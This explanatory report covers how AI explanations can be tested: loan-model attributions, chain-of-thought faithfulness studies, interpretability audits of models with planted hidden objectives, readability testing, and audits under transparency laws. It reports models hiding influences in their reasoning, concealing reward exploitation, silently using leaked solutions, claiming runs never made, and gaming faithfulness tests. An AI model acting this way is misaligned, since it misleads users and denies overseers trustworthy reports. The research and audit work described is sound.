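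Regions can be far smaller than that. In one constructed example, data points lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle one differently. Any straight-line explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. With forty inputs, that limit is about one case in four billion billion, so a consumer group could never collect enough letters.

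This example is deliberately awkward, and the bank's data would not look like nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that some rule-based explanations of ordinary tables with few inputs can be audited. Their framework also excludes Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a rule, so the theorem does not directly cover the bank's letters. But applicants who pooled those letters would have even less to compare, because the letters contain no claims about anyone else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend appointing an auditor with more access to the model, who could invent as many applicants inside a region as the test requires.

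### Fixing the method, or changing the model

*ExpProof* (2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues by extending zero-knowledge proofs from scores to explanations. The bank commits to one model and one set of explanation settings, and each explanation comes with a proof that the bank used both. The bank can then no longer pick a convenient method for each applicant, but it still chooses the settings it commits to. In the two-input example, it could commit to a baseline of (8, 7) and prove that income was the main reason, or commit to (8, 8) and prove that history was. The proof is most useful when a regulator or a standard has chosen the settings.

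Handing decisions back to loan officers would not guarantee that the reasons given were the real ones. Phillips and colleagues review evidence that people are poor judges of why they decided something. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

The more radical alternative is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. ISO/IEC calls a model intrinsically interpretable if its structure or content presents its criteria and decision process in a way people can understand. It notes that a model with millions of visible parameters would not usually qualify. Bordt and colleagues say that developers will have to use intrinsically interpretable models if the law demands strong explainability, and that this may hold back innovation. They expect these models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this in an adversarial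 setting.

Although the two-input model is interpretable, its main reason for refusal still depended on the baseline. Instead of naming a main reason, the bank can print the whole calculation, 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, beside the cut-off of 30. The applicant can check the sum and see that raising history by three points, or income by four, would be enough. With forty inputs the calculation would fill a page, and a simpler model might predict defaults less well. An auditor would also have to check separately how the bank turns years of repayment records into a "history" of 5.

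## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning serve as evidence?

Nobody can print a language model's whole calculation beside its answer. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read appeals from refused applicants and recommend whether a loan officer should reconsider. For a 600-word appeal and a 150-word recommendation, feature attribution could give a number for each input word's effect on each output word, but that would produce 90,000 numbers. It would also need a neutral value for the word "not", and deleting the word isn't neutral because it reverses the meaning of "I have not missed a payment". Even a correct attribution would show only that a word affected the output, not how the model used it.

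Developers and users therefore turn to the model's own explanations. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, in text called a chain of thought, and users can also ask any model to explain an answer afterward. Both kinds of text are easy to obtain and read. But a model generates them the same way it generates other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached its answer.

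### Three ways for written reasoning to mislead

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful to the reasoning the model actually used, each with its own test.

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes reasons to fit it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
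| The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words do not describe what it computes | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that readers cannot see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse |

The standard test now uses a planted cue, or hint. At the bank, an auditor could take 400 appeals in which the model recommended reconsidering, add the sentence "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and run them again. If the recommendation changed to refusal in 60 cases and the reasoning mentioned the manager in 24 of those, the model's faithfulness rate would be 40%.

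The manager's opinion may not have caused all 60 changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. If 12 of the 400 recommendations changed to refusal on a second run without the added sentence, the manager's opinion probably caused only about 48 of the changes, and the true rate would be nearer 50%. An auditor needs this control run to avoid faulting a model for leaving out a cue that had no effect.

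### What the tests found

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known study, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. The rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor should not treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

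Young repeated the exercise in early 2026 with 12 models that anyone can download. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, and included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key supposedly obtained without authorisation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each had acknowledged the hint.

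| Model | Study | Rate of acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 40% |

Young attributes the apparent near-doubling of DeepSeek-R1's score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79% of the time, the professor 54%, and their own supposed earlier answer 36%. A bank's files are more likely to contain equivalents of the last two, such as a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision.

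Young also ran separate keyword searches on the reasoning and the final answers, and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of cases in the reasoning and about 28.6% in the answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. Applicants who see only the final answer could miss an influence recorded in the bank's logs.

A September 2026 test of a more recent model found something similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test that gave models coding tasks in which the files already contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and the test covered the model's final message, not its reasoning.

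### What a low rate means

A low rate shows that the reasoning leaves out factors that affected the answer. If the bank's model recommends refusal and its reasoning never mentions the applicant's nationality, an auditor cannot rule out that nationality played a part. To find out, the auditor would have to change the nationality and run the appeal again.

It does not show that everything else in the reasoning is false, or that the model was trying to deceive anyone. A hint is also an unusually easy shortcut, since the model can just copy the answer. On a long calculation, where the model may need the written steps, the text could be a better guide to its reasoning. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints.

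A high acknowledgment rate is also limited evidence, because it covers only the kinds of hint that testers thought to plant. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test using only harmful hints would have made the model look highly faithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure what explanations tell people instead of what they leave out. They gave a second model a question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It made one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

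NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions about the bank's model were right 80% of the time without its explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening when it let a car continue towards four men, but it swerved when the four people ahead were women.

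These results are good evidence that self-explanations are worth reading, but weaker evidence that they give the real causes of a model's answers. The questions also had only two possible answers and mostly came from tables of data, which are easier to vary than an applicant's letter.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools can give an auditor evidence that does not depend on what a model writes, because they examine the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One type, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers into features that people can often give a label, such as "AI regulation". Others translate the numbers directly into sentences.

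Researchers test such tools by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. In a study by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams with different levels of access investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how people scored it and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. The teams also could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

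*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. It contains 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questions a model, uses whatever extra tool it has, and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any of them is right.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Access to internals | Success rate |
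|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the first words of the reply already filled in | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Adjustments to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

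The three best tools did not need access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but a great deal in some cases. On one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Tools that translate internal activity into sentences raised them to 14, and a tool without internal access raised them to 15.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the agent found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group, whose training included documents describing the behaviour. The rate fell to 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In that group, most tools made the agent less successful. An auditor of a commercial model does not know which group the model resembles.

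The benchmark results rule out treating access to a model's internals as proof of a thorough audit, but they do not show that interpretability has little to offer. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and often failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a case in which a sparse autoencoder identified features about programming tests, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, and the agent still asked generic questions. A better investigator might do more with the same tools.

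### How developers use this evidence

Anthropic's September system card uses both written reasoning and internal activity. Its "unfaithful thinking" score was slightly higher for Mythos 5.1 than for Claude Opus 5 but lower than for Claude Mythos 5. The score measures whether the reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only the final output. Because this compares two pieces of text, a model whose reasoning and answer gave the same false account would do well.

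Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told a user that a strategy had won "in my runs", although it had not run anything. The tool's readings described the passage as invented, and a reader could confirm this because the model had no means of running code. Without such an independent check, the reading is just another explanation whose faithfulness somebody has to test. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so the findings do not show how common such behaviour is.

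The summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos 5 nevertheless cites interpretability results as evidence that the model was aware it was breaking rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies more on written reasoning. OpenAI searched the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested and found them in 9.6% of simulated tasks, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The 9.6% could therefore be an undercount, and the increase over the older model could be understated. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

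Davies and Bearman compared disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. No company reported a full set of faithfulness tests, and those that did report results used different methods, so their models are difficult to compare.

### Choosing a pass mark

A conformance test would need a threshold, such as requiring a model to acknowledge at least 80% of the hints that changed its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the result would depend on the grader. Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases from the 12 models. The last column below applies the 80% threshold to the published rates.

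| Grader | Overall rate | Highest-scoring model | Models that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search for set phrases | 74.4% | Qwen3.5-27B | 5 |
| The same search, with three language models voting on the remaining cases | 82.6% | Qwen3.5-27B | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 3 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale would pass under all three graders. Qwen3.5-27B came first under two of them but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the disagreement was about whether mentioning a suggestion is enough. If the reasoning includes "a professor suggests B, but let me work it out" and then reaches B through doubtful steps, a phrase search counts it as faithful. A stricter grader counts it as faithful only if the reasoning gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

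A standard could settle this by specifying the grader, just as it could specify the baseline for a feature attribution. It would also have to fix the hints and their position, because *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on how and where the hints are given. Otherwise, a developer could influence its result by choosing the hints. The difference between DeepSeek's two models suggests that the result would apply only to the version tested.

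The test also gets harder to run as models improve, because a model that ignores hints produces few changed answers to examine. With only 60 changed recommendations, the bank's rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 53%. Mayne and colleagues call this loss of information the "vanishing signal problem". Their measure avoids it because it does not rely on tricking the model.

### Training towards the test

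Developers could train a model specifically to raise its faithfulness score. *Position* (2026) presents this as an opportunity and argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. If a model's reasoning gives a missed payment as the deciding factor, removing the missed payment should change the outcome, and developers can reward models for this consistency.

This is reasonable if the model learns the general habit. It might instead learn to mention anything in the prompt that looks like a planted hint, which would satisfy a phrase search without making the rest of its reasoning more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. A model could also do better on the prediction test by writing "I would also refuse most similar appeals", which helps a predictor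 but gives the applicant no reason for the refusal.

Keeping some hints secret would help, as would checking the results with a kind of test that the developer had not trained the model on. Both require an assessor who can run new tests on the model and read its full reasoning. Developers often withhold that reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models.

### Require it now, or wait?

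Davies and Bearman argue for disclosure now. Developers already publish system cards and run many of the tests, so reporting the results would take little extra work and would not restrict what they build. Regular figures would show a decline in faithfulness before it caused a failure, and would give each company some assurance that its competitors were not letting faithfulness slip. But disclosure does not necessarily stop a company from releasing a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that its reasoning had become substantially less useful for monitoring.

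The case for waiting is that the measurements are not ready. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations at all, and a regulator who used Young's three graders would get three different lists of compliant models.

These objections apply much more strongly to requiring a pass mark than to requiring disclosure. A standard could already require developers to run several kinds of faithfulness test on each major release, publish the hints and grading instructions once they are no longer in use, and give qualified assessors the full transcripts. An auditor could check whether developers had met these requirements, and other researchers could regrade old transcripts when better methods appear. Waiting to require disclosure would lose that record, because developers may withdraw old models before anyone has tested them. But a model that acknowledged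 10% of its hints would conform as fully as one that acknowledged 90%, so the bank would still have to read the figures before using the model in an appeal.

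## How can a test show that people understand what they are told?

A loan refusal letter can be faithful to the model and still be incomprehensible to the applicant. IEEE 7001 and Article 13 of the AI Act require information that its readers can understand, though Article 13 covers only information for deployers. Two other EU rules give the refused applicant a right to an explanation.

### What the law expects an applicant to understand

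The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means for credit scores.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

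The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see.

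According to the Court, the right is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. A tester can therefore check whether readers are able to state which of their data the bank used and what would have changed the outcome. The ruling does not specify how many readers must be able to do this.

Under the newer right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the bank would have to give refused applicants "clear and meaningful explanations" of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that people make using the model's output, but only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. The article could still help an applicant whose file a loan officer had properly considered. If officers approve refusals in batches without opening the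 files, the applicant has a good argument that the decision was fully automated and that the GDPR applies.

It is also unclear when applicants can start using Article 86. The start date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* is August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the main duties for credit-scoring systems to December 2027.

### Four tests of understanding

Giving people a task tests their understanding better than asking whether they understood. Asking is the easiest test, but someone who has misread a letter will often answer yes.

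| Test | Task at the bank |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output | A loan officer reads a new application and guesses the score before seeing it |
| Predicting the effect of a change | An applicant chooses which of two debts to pay off to raise the score |
| Noticing errors | An officer reviews files that include some scores the tester knows to be wrong |
| Relying on the model only when it is right | An officer decides on past applications with known outcomes, with the model's help |

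The second test suits applicants, and the other three suit loan officers. In their 2026 prediction test, Mayne and colleagues used language models instead of human readers. This is much cheaper, but a language model may understand an explanation that an applicant cannot.

Testing reliance on a model takes two measurements: how often people follow it when it is right, and how often they override it when it is wrong. Say the model is right about 80 of 100 past loans and wrong about 20. One officer follows it every time and gets 80 right. Another follows it on 76 of the 80 and overrides it on four of the 20, which also makes 80. Because an officer who exercises judgement can have the same overall accuracy as one who always follows the model, a tester should report the two rates separately. The bank also knows the outcomes only for people it lent to, so the tester would have to plant errors to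 test whether officers catch wrongful refusals.

Psychologists also measure the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

An officer who puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 20% has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. This weight measures how much the model influenced the officer, but not whether the officer was right to rely on it.

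### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2021) covers most of these tests in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a clear model that showed the weight of each input, and others saw a black box. The model used either two inputs or eight. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

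In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-input model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on average than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so a questionnaire would have recorded a benefit that did not appear in their decisions.

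The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see this figure on the screen corrected the price less than people who could not. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference between clear and black-box models.

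The experiments show that success on one test of understanding is not a substitute for success on another. A standard that tested only prediction would have ranked the clear two-input model first. The experiments provide too little evidence to conclude that transparency generally makes people worse at spotting errors, because the participants were online workers with no stake in the prices and the finding about mistakes comes largely from one invented apartment.

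The bank could use both remedies. Its officers could record their own view before seeing the score, and the software could flag unusual applications. A tester would then insert some wrong scores to see whether either change helped.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Aviation regulators face the same problem with operators who may have only seconds to react. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places explainability for development and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, alongside the checks on how a system learned, and covers human factors in a separate chapter. The division makes sense because an engineer investigating a fault can spend a week studying an explanation that would be useless to a pilot during a landing.

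EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the existing rules for each branch of aviation.

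In a September 2026 paper, EASA asks for a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context". An assessor has to judge what that means, as with "sufficiently transparent" in the AI Act. EASA is more specific about the human role. It warns that merely placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and says the role should include training, alerting, override and recovery. An assessor could test each of these in a flight simulator, for example by giving the crew a wrong recommendation and timing how long they take to reject it. The bank could do something similar with old files.

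### The test for medicine leaflets

The leaflets inside medicine boxes are a precedent for testing ordinary readers with a pass mark. For medicines authorised since October 30, 2005, EU law has required manufacturers to consult patients to make sure that the leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use". The European Commission's 2009 guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM) reproduces as *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), describes one way to do this, but companies can justify other methods.

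An interviewer first tries out the questions on three to six people. Ten participants then each answer 12 to 15 questions about a full-colour mock-up of the leaflet, in a session of up to 45 minutes. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until ten of them give satisfactory results, then confirms the final version with ten more. Participants have to find the information, put it into their own words and describe what they would do. The questions use different wording from the leaflet, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases.

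A leaflet passes if, on every question, 90% of participants find the answer and 90% of those understand it. That makes 81%, which the guideline rounds down to 16 people out of 20. The 16 can be different people for each question. Croatia's regulator, HALMED, still uses this pass mark in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

Questions that test understanding are hard to write. The UK's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* suggests asking what people would do if they noticed unusual aches in their legs after starting the tablets. Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, warns in the presentation *User test* against yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is "talk to your doctor". People can answer both kinds correctly without having understood anything.

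With 20 participants, luck matters too:

| Share of all readers who understand a point | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

A company could therefore keep testing a mediocre leaflet until a sample passed by chance. With five attempts, a point that only 70% of readers understand has a 74% chance of passing at least once. The guideline limits this by requiring companies to submit the responses and every version they tested.

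### Did the leaflets get better?

The best evidence comes from a related document, the information sheet for people considering a clinical trial. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it...*, took the sheet from a real leukaemia trial, tested it and rewrote it twice. They then randomly assigned people aged 55 or over to read the original or the final version, and interviewed 116 of them. All 21 key facts were found and understood by 66% of those who read the final version, compared with 15% of those who read the original. The trial's aim could be explained by 49 of the 61 people who read the final version and 18 of the 55 who read the original.

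This is a large effect, but experts in writing and design also worked on the revision, so we cannot attribute all of it to testing. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* discloses that Raynor directs a company that sells such tests.

The study also shows a weakness in the pass mark, because a document can come very close to passing while half its readers miss something important. In the last round before the randomised comparison, the sheet met the 16-out-of-20 standard on 20 of its 21 questions, but only ten of the 20 participants got everything right.

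The evidence is weaker for the leaflets themselves. *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (van Dijk, Patrício Monteiro and colleagues, 2014) surveyed patients' groups, health professionals and companies for the European Commission. Leaflets written since the rule came in had a reputation for being clearer, but the language was still often too complex. Companies need to test only one language version, and translators sometimes turn plain words back into formal ones. Regulators can also demand late changes that companies never test with patients. The European Commission accepted most of this in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) and recommended more rounds of testing.

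An earlier German study, Diapharm's *Many package leaflets are still difficult to read* (2010), reports that fewer than half of the 100 most prescribed medicines had an easy-to-read leaflet. This result is not as bad as it looks, because many of those medicines were older than the rule and nobody had been obliged to test their leaflets.

### Testing the refusal letter

Unlike a medicine leaflet, the bank's letter changes with the applicant. With forty inputs, there are 780 possible pairs of reasons. The bank could test the six most common pairs with 20 people each, and check the wording of the remaining reasons in smaller tests.

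The participants should be people who might plausibly apply for a loan. Following the leaflet guideline, the bank would exclude anyone who works in lending and make sure to include people who find written information difficult. The questions for the letter about card balances and time at the current address might include these:

| Question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|
| In your own words, why did the bank turn this person down? | They owe a lot on their cards and moved recently |
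| This person has £1,000 to put towards either a credit card or a car loan. Which would help more with this bank, and why? | The card, because the letter is about card debt |
| What part did a computer play in the decision? | It produced the score that led to the refusal |
| The person has actually lived there for four years. What should they do? | Contact the bank and ask it to correct the record and look again |

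Under the 16-out-of-20 rule, the letter would probably fail. The applicants from the first section who took "high card balances" to mean all their debts would get the second question wrong. The fourth question would show that the letter does not tell people how to challenge a decision. Both faults are easy to fix before the next round.

Even with a pass, many people could misunderstand what they are told. If the bank refuses 900 people a month and 80% of them understand a given point, 180 do not. Test participants in a quiet room may also read more carefully than someone who has just lost the chance to buy a car.

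A more serious limitation is that the answers in the right-hand column come from the letter. If the letter gives the wrong reasons, participants who repeat them still pass, and more participants will pass if the letter is clearer. Medicine leaflets have a similar problem. Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues point out in *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* that EU leaflets do not separate symptoms the drug causes from symptoms people would have had anyway, so someone could understand every word and still overestimate the danger.

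For some questions, the bank can take the correct answers from the model instead of the letter. Before the interviews, the tester would rerun the application once with £1,000 less owed on the card and once with £1,000 less owed on the car loan. The correct answer would be whichever change raised the score more. If the letter were misleading, people who had understood it would get the question wrong. This would check the advice that applicants are most likely to follow, though it would not establish that the letter is faithful in general.

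### Cost and recruitment

The usual objection to such tests is that they are expensive. Twenty interviews of 45 minutes take 15 hours, so testing six versions of the letter would take 90 hours, plus the time to recruit people and analyse their answers. That is a modest cost for a bank that sends more than 10,000 refusals a year, but a large one for a small lender. Medicines regulators reduce the cost by accepting a "bridging report", which relies on an earlier test of a similar leaflet. Small lenders could share a tested template in the same way. Sherwood is sceptical of leaflets that rely on three or more earlier tests, because the borrowed parts still have to fit together.

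Tests of loan officers would cost more because measuring how often they catch errors requires many planted errors. Officers who know about the test will also look harder than usual.

The objection about recruitment is harder to answer. Suppose 95% of graduates understand the letter, but only 60% of people who left school at 16 do. A sample of 15 graduates and five early leavers would produce about 17 correct answers and pass. A sample of five graduates and 15 early leavers would produce about 14 and fail. A bank that chooses its own participants can therefore largely determine the result, even if all its questions are fair.

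Regulators have seen such problems in tests of leaflets. *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen* (2008) describes submitted tests with poor mock-ups, and identifies the choice of questions and the scoring as critical points. HALMED now requires reports to include participants' age, gender and education, so an assessor can see if the sample is lopsided. A standard for refusal letters could go further by fixing the proportions of participants in advance and requiring the letter to pass separately among people who find reading difficult. Five such people would be too few for that, so the bank would need to recruit another 15.

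## What happened when compliance with transparency rules was checked?

Several AI transparency rules have been in force long enough for outsiders to check whether organisations follow them. New York City's law on hiring software is an especially useful example because students, civil-rights researchers, the city and the state all examined compliance and formed different impressions.

### Hiring software in New York City

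Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has covered employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must compare the tool's outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

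In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (2024), spending up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover it. Some may also email the notice after someone applies, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

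For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city had no public collection of audits, and some employers erased old results by posting each new audit at the same web address.

The audits often lacked demographic data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that these gaps could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advances ten of them. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.79. In the worst case, where the ten were men and the 30 rejected applicants were women, it would be 0.63.

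They also criticise measures that do not match how employers use the tools. When a tool scores candidates, the audit compares how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a good ratio at the median and still interview hardly any women.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*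 reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

Nobody has established that all 17 potential violations were actual violations. Vague requirements may explain part of the difference between the two reviews, but so may careless reviewing. The city's staff didn't use their formal workbook for such cases or consult the city's technology office, though they could have done both. The comparison would be better evidence about the law's wording if both sets of reviewers had followed the workbook.

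The sample also left out employers that had not published an audit, which were the most likely to be hiding something. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find the others. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

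The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations.

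Resources may be less of an obstacle now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Law firms have a commercial reason to warn clients about enforcement, but increases in staff and budget are more concrete than a promise to improve enforcement.

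### Paid audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they meet their duties under the law. Zornetta (2026) presents these audits as a response to an old problem, that outsiders could not verify what platforms wrote in their transparency reports. Critics had long dismissed those reports as public relations.

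Nineteen providers published the first round of audits at the end of 2024. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections, most opinions were "positive" or "positive with comments". X was the only provider to receive a negative opinion, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors declined to give an opinion in four cases where the European Commission was already investigating the provider.

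The positive opinions mean less than they appear to. Auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk it identified to a stated countermeasure. A platform could therefore satisfy the auditors with a time limit for teenagers that hardly any of them used.

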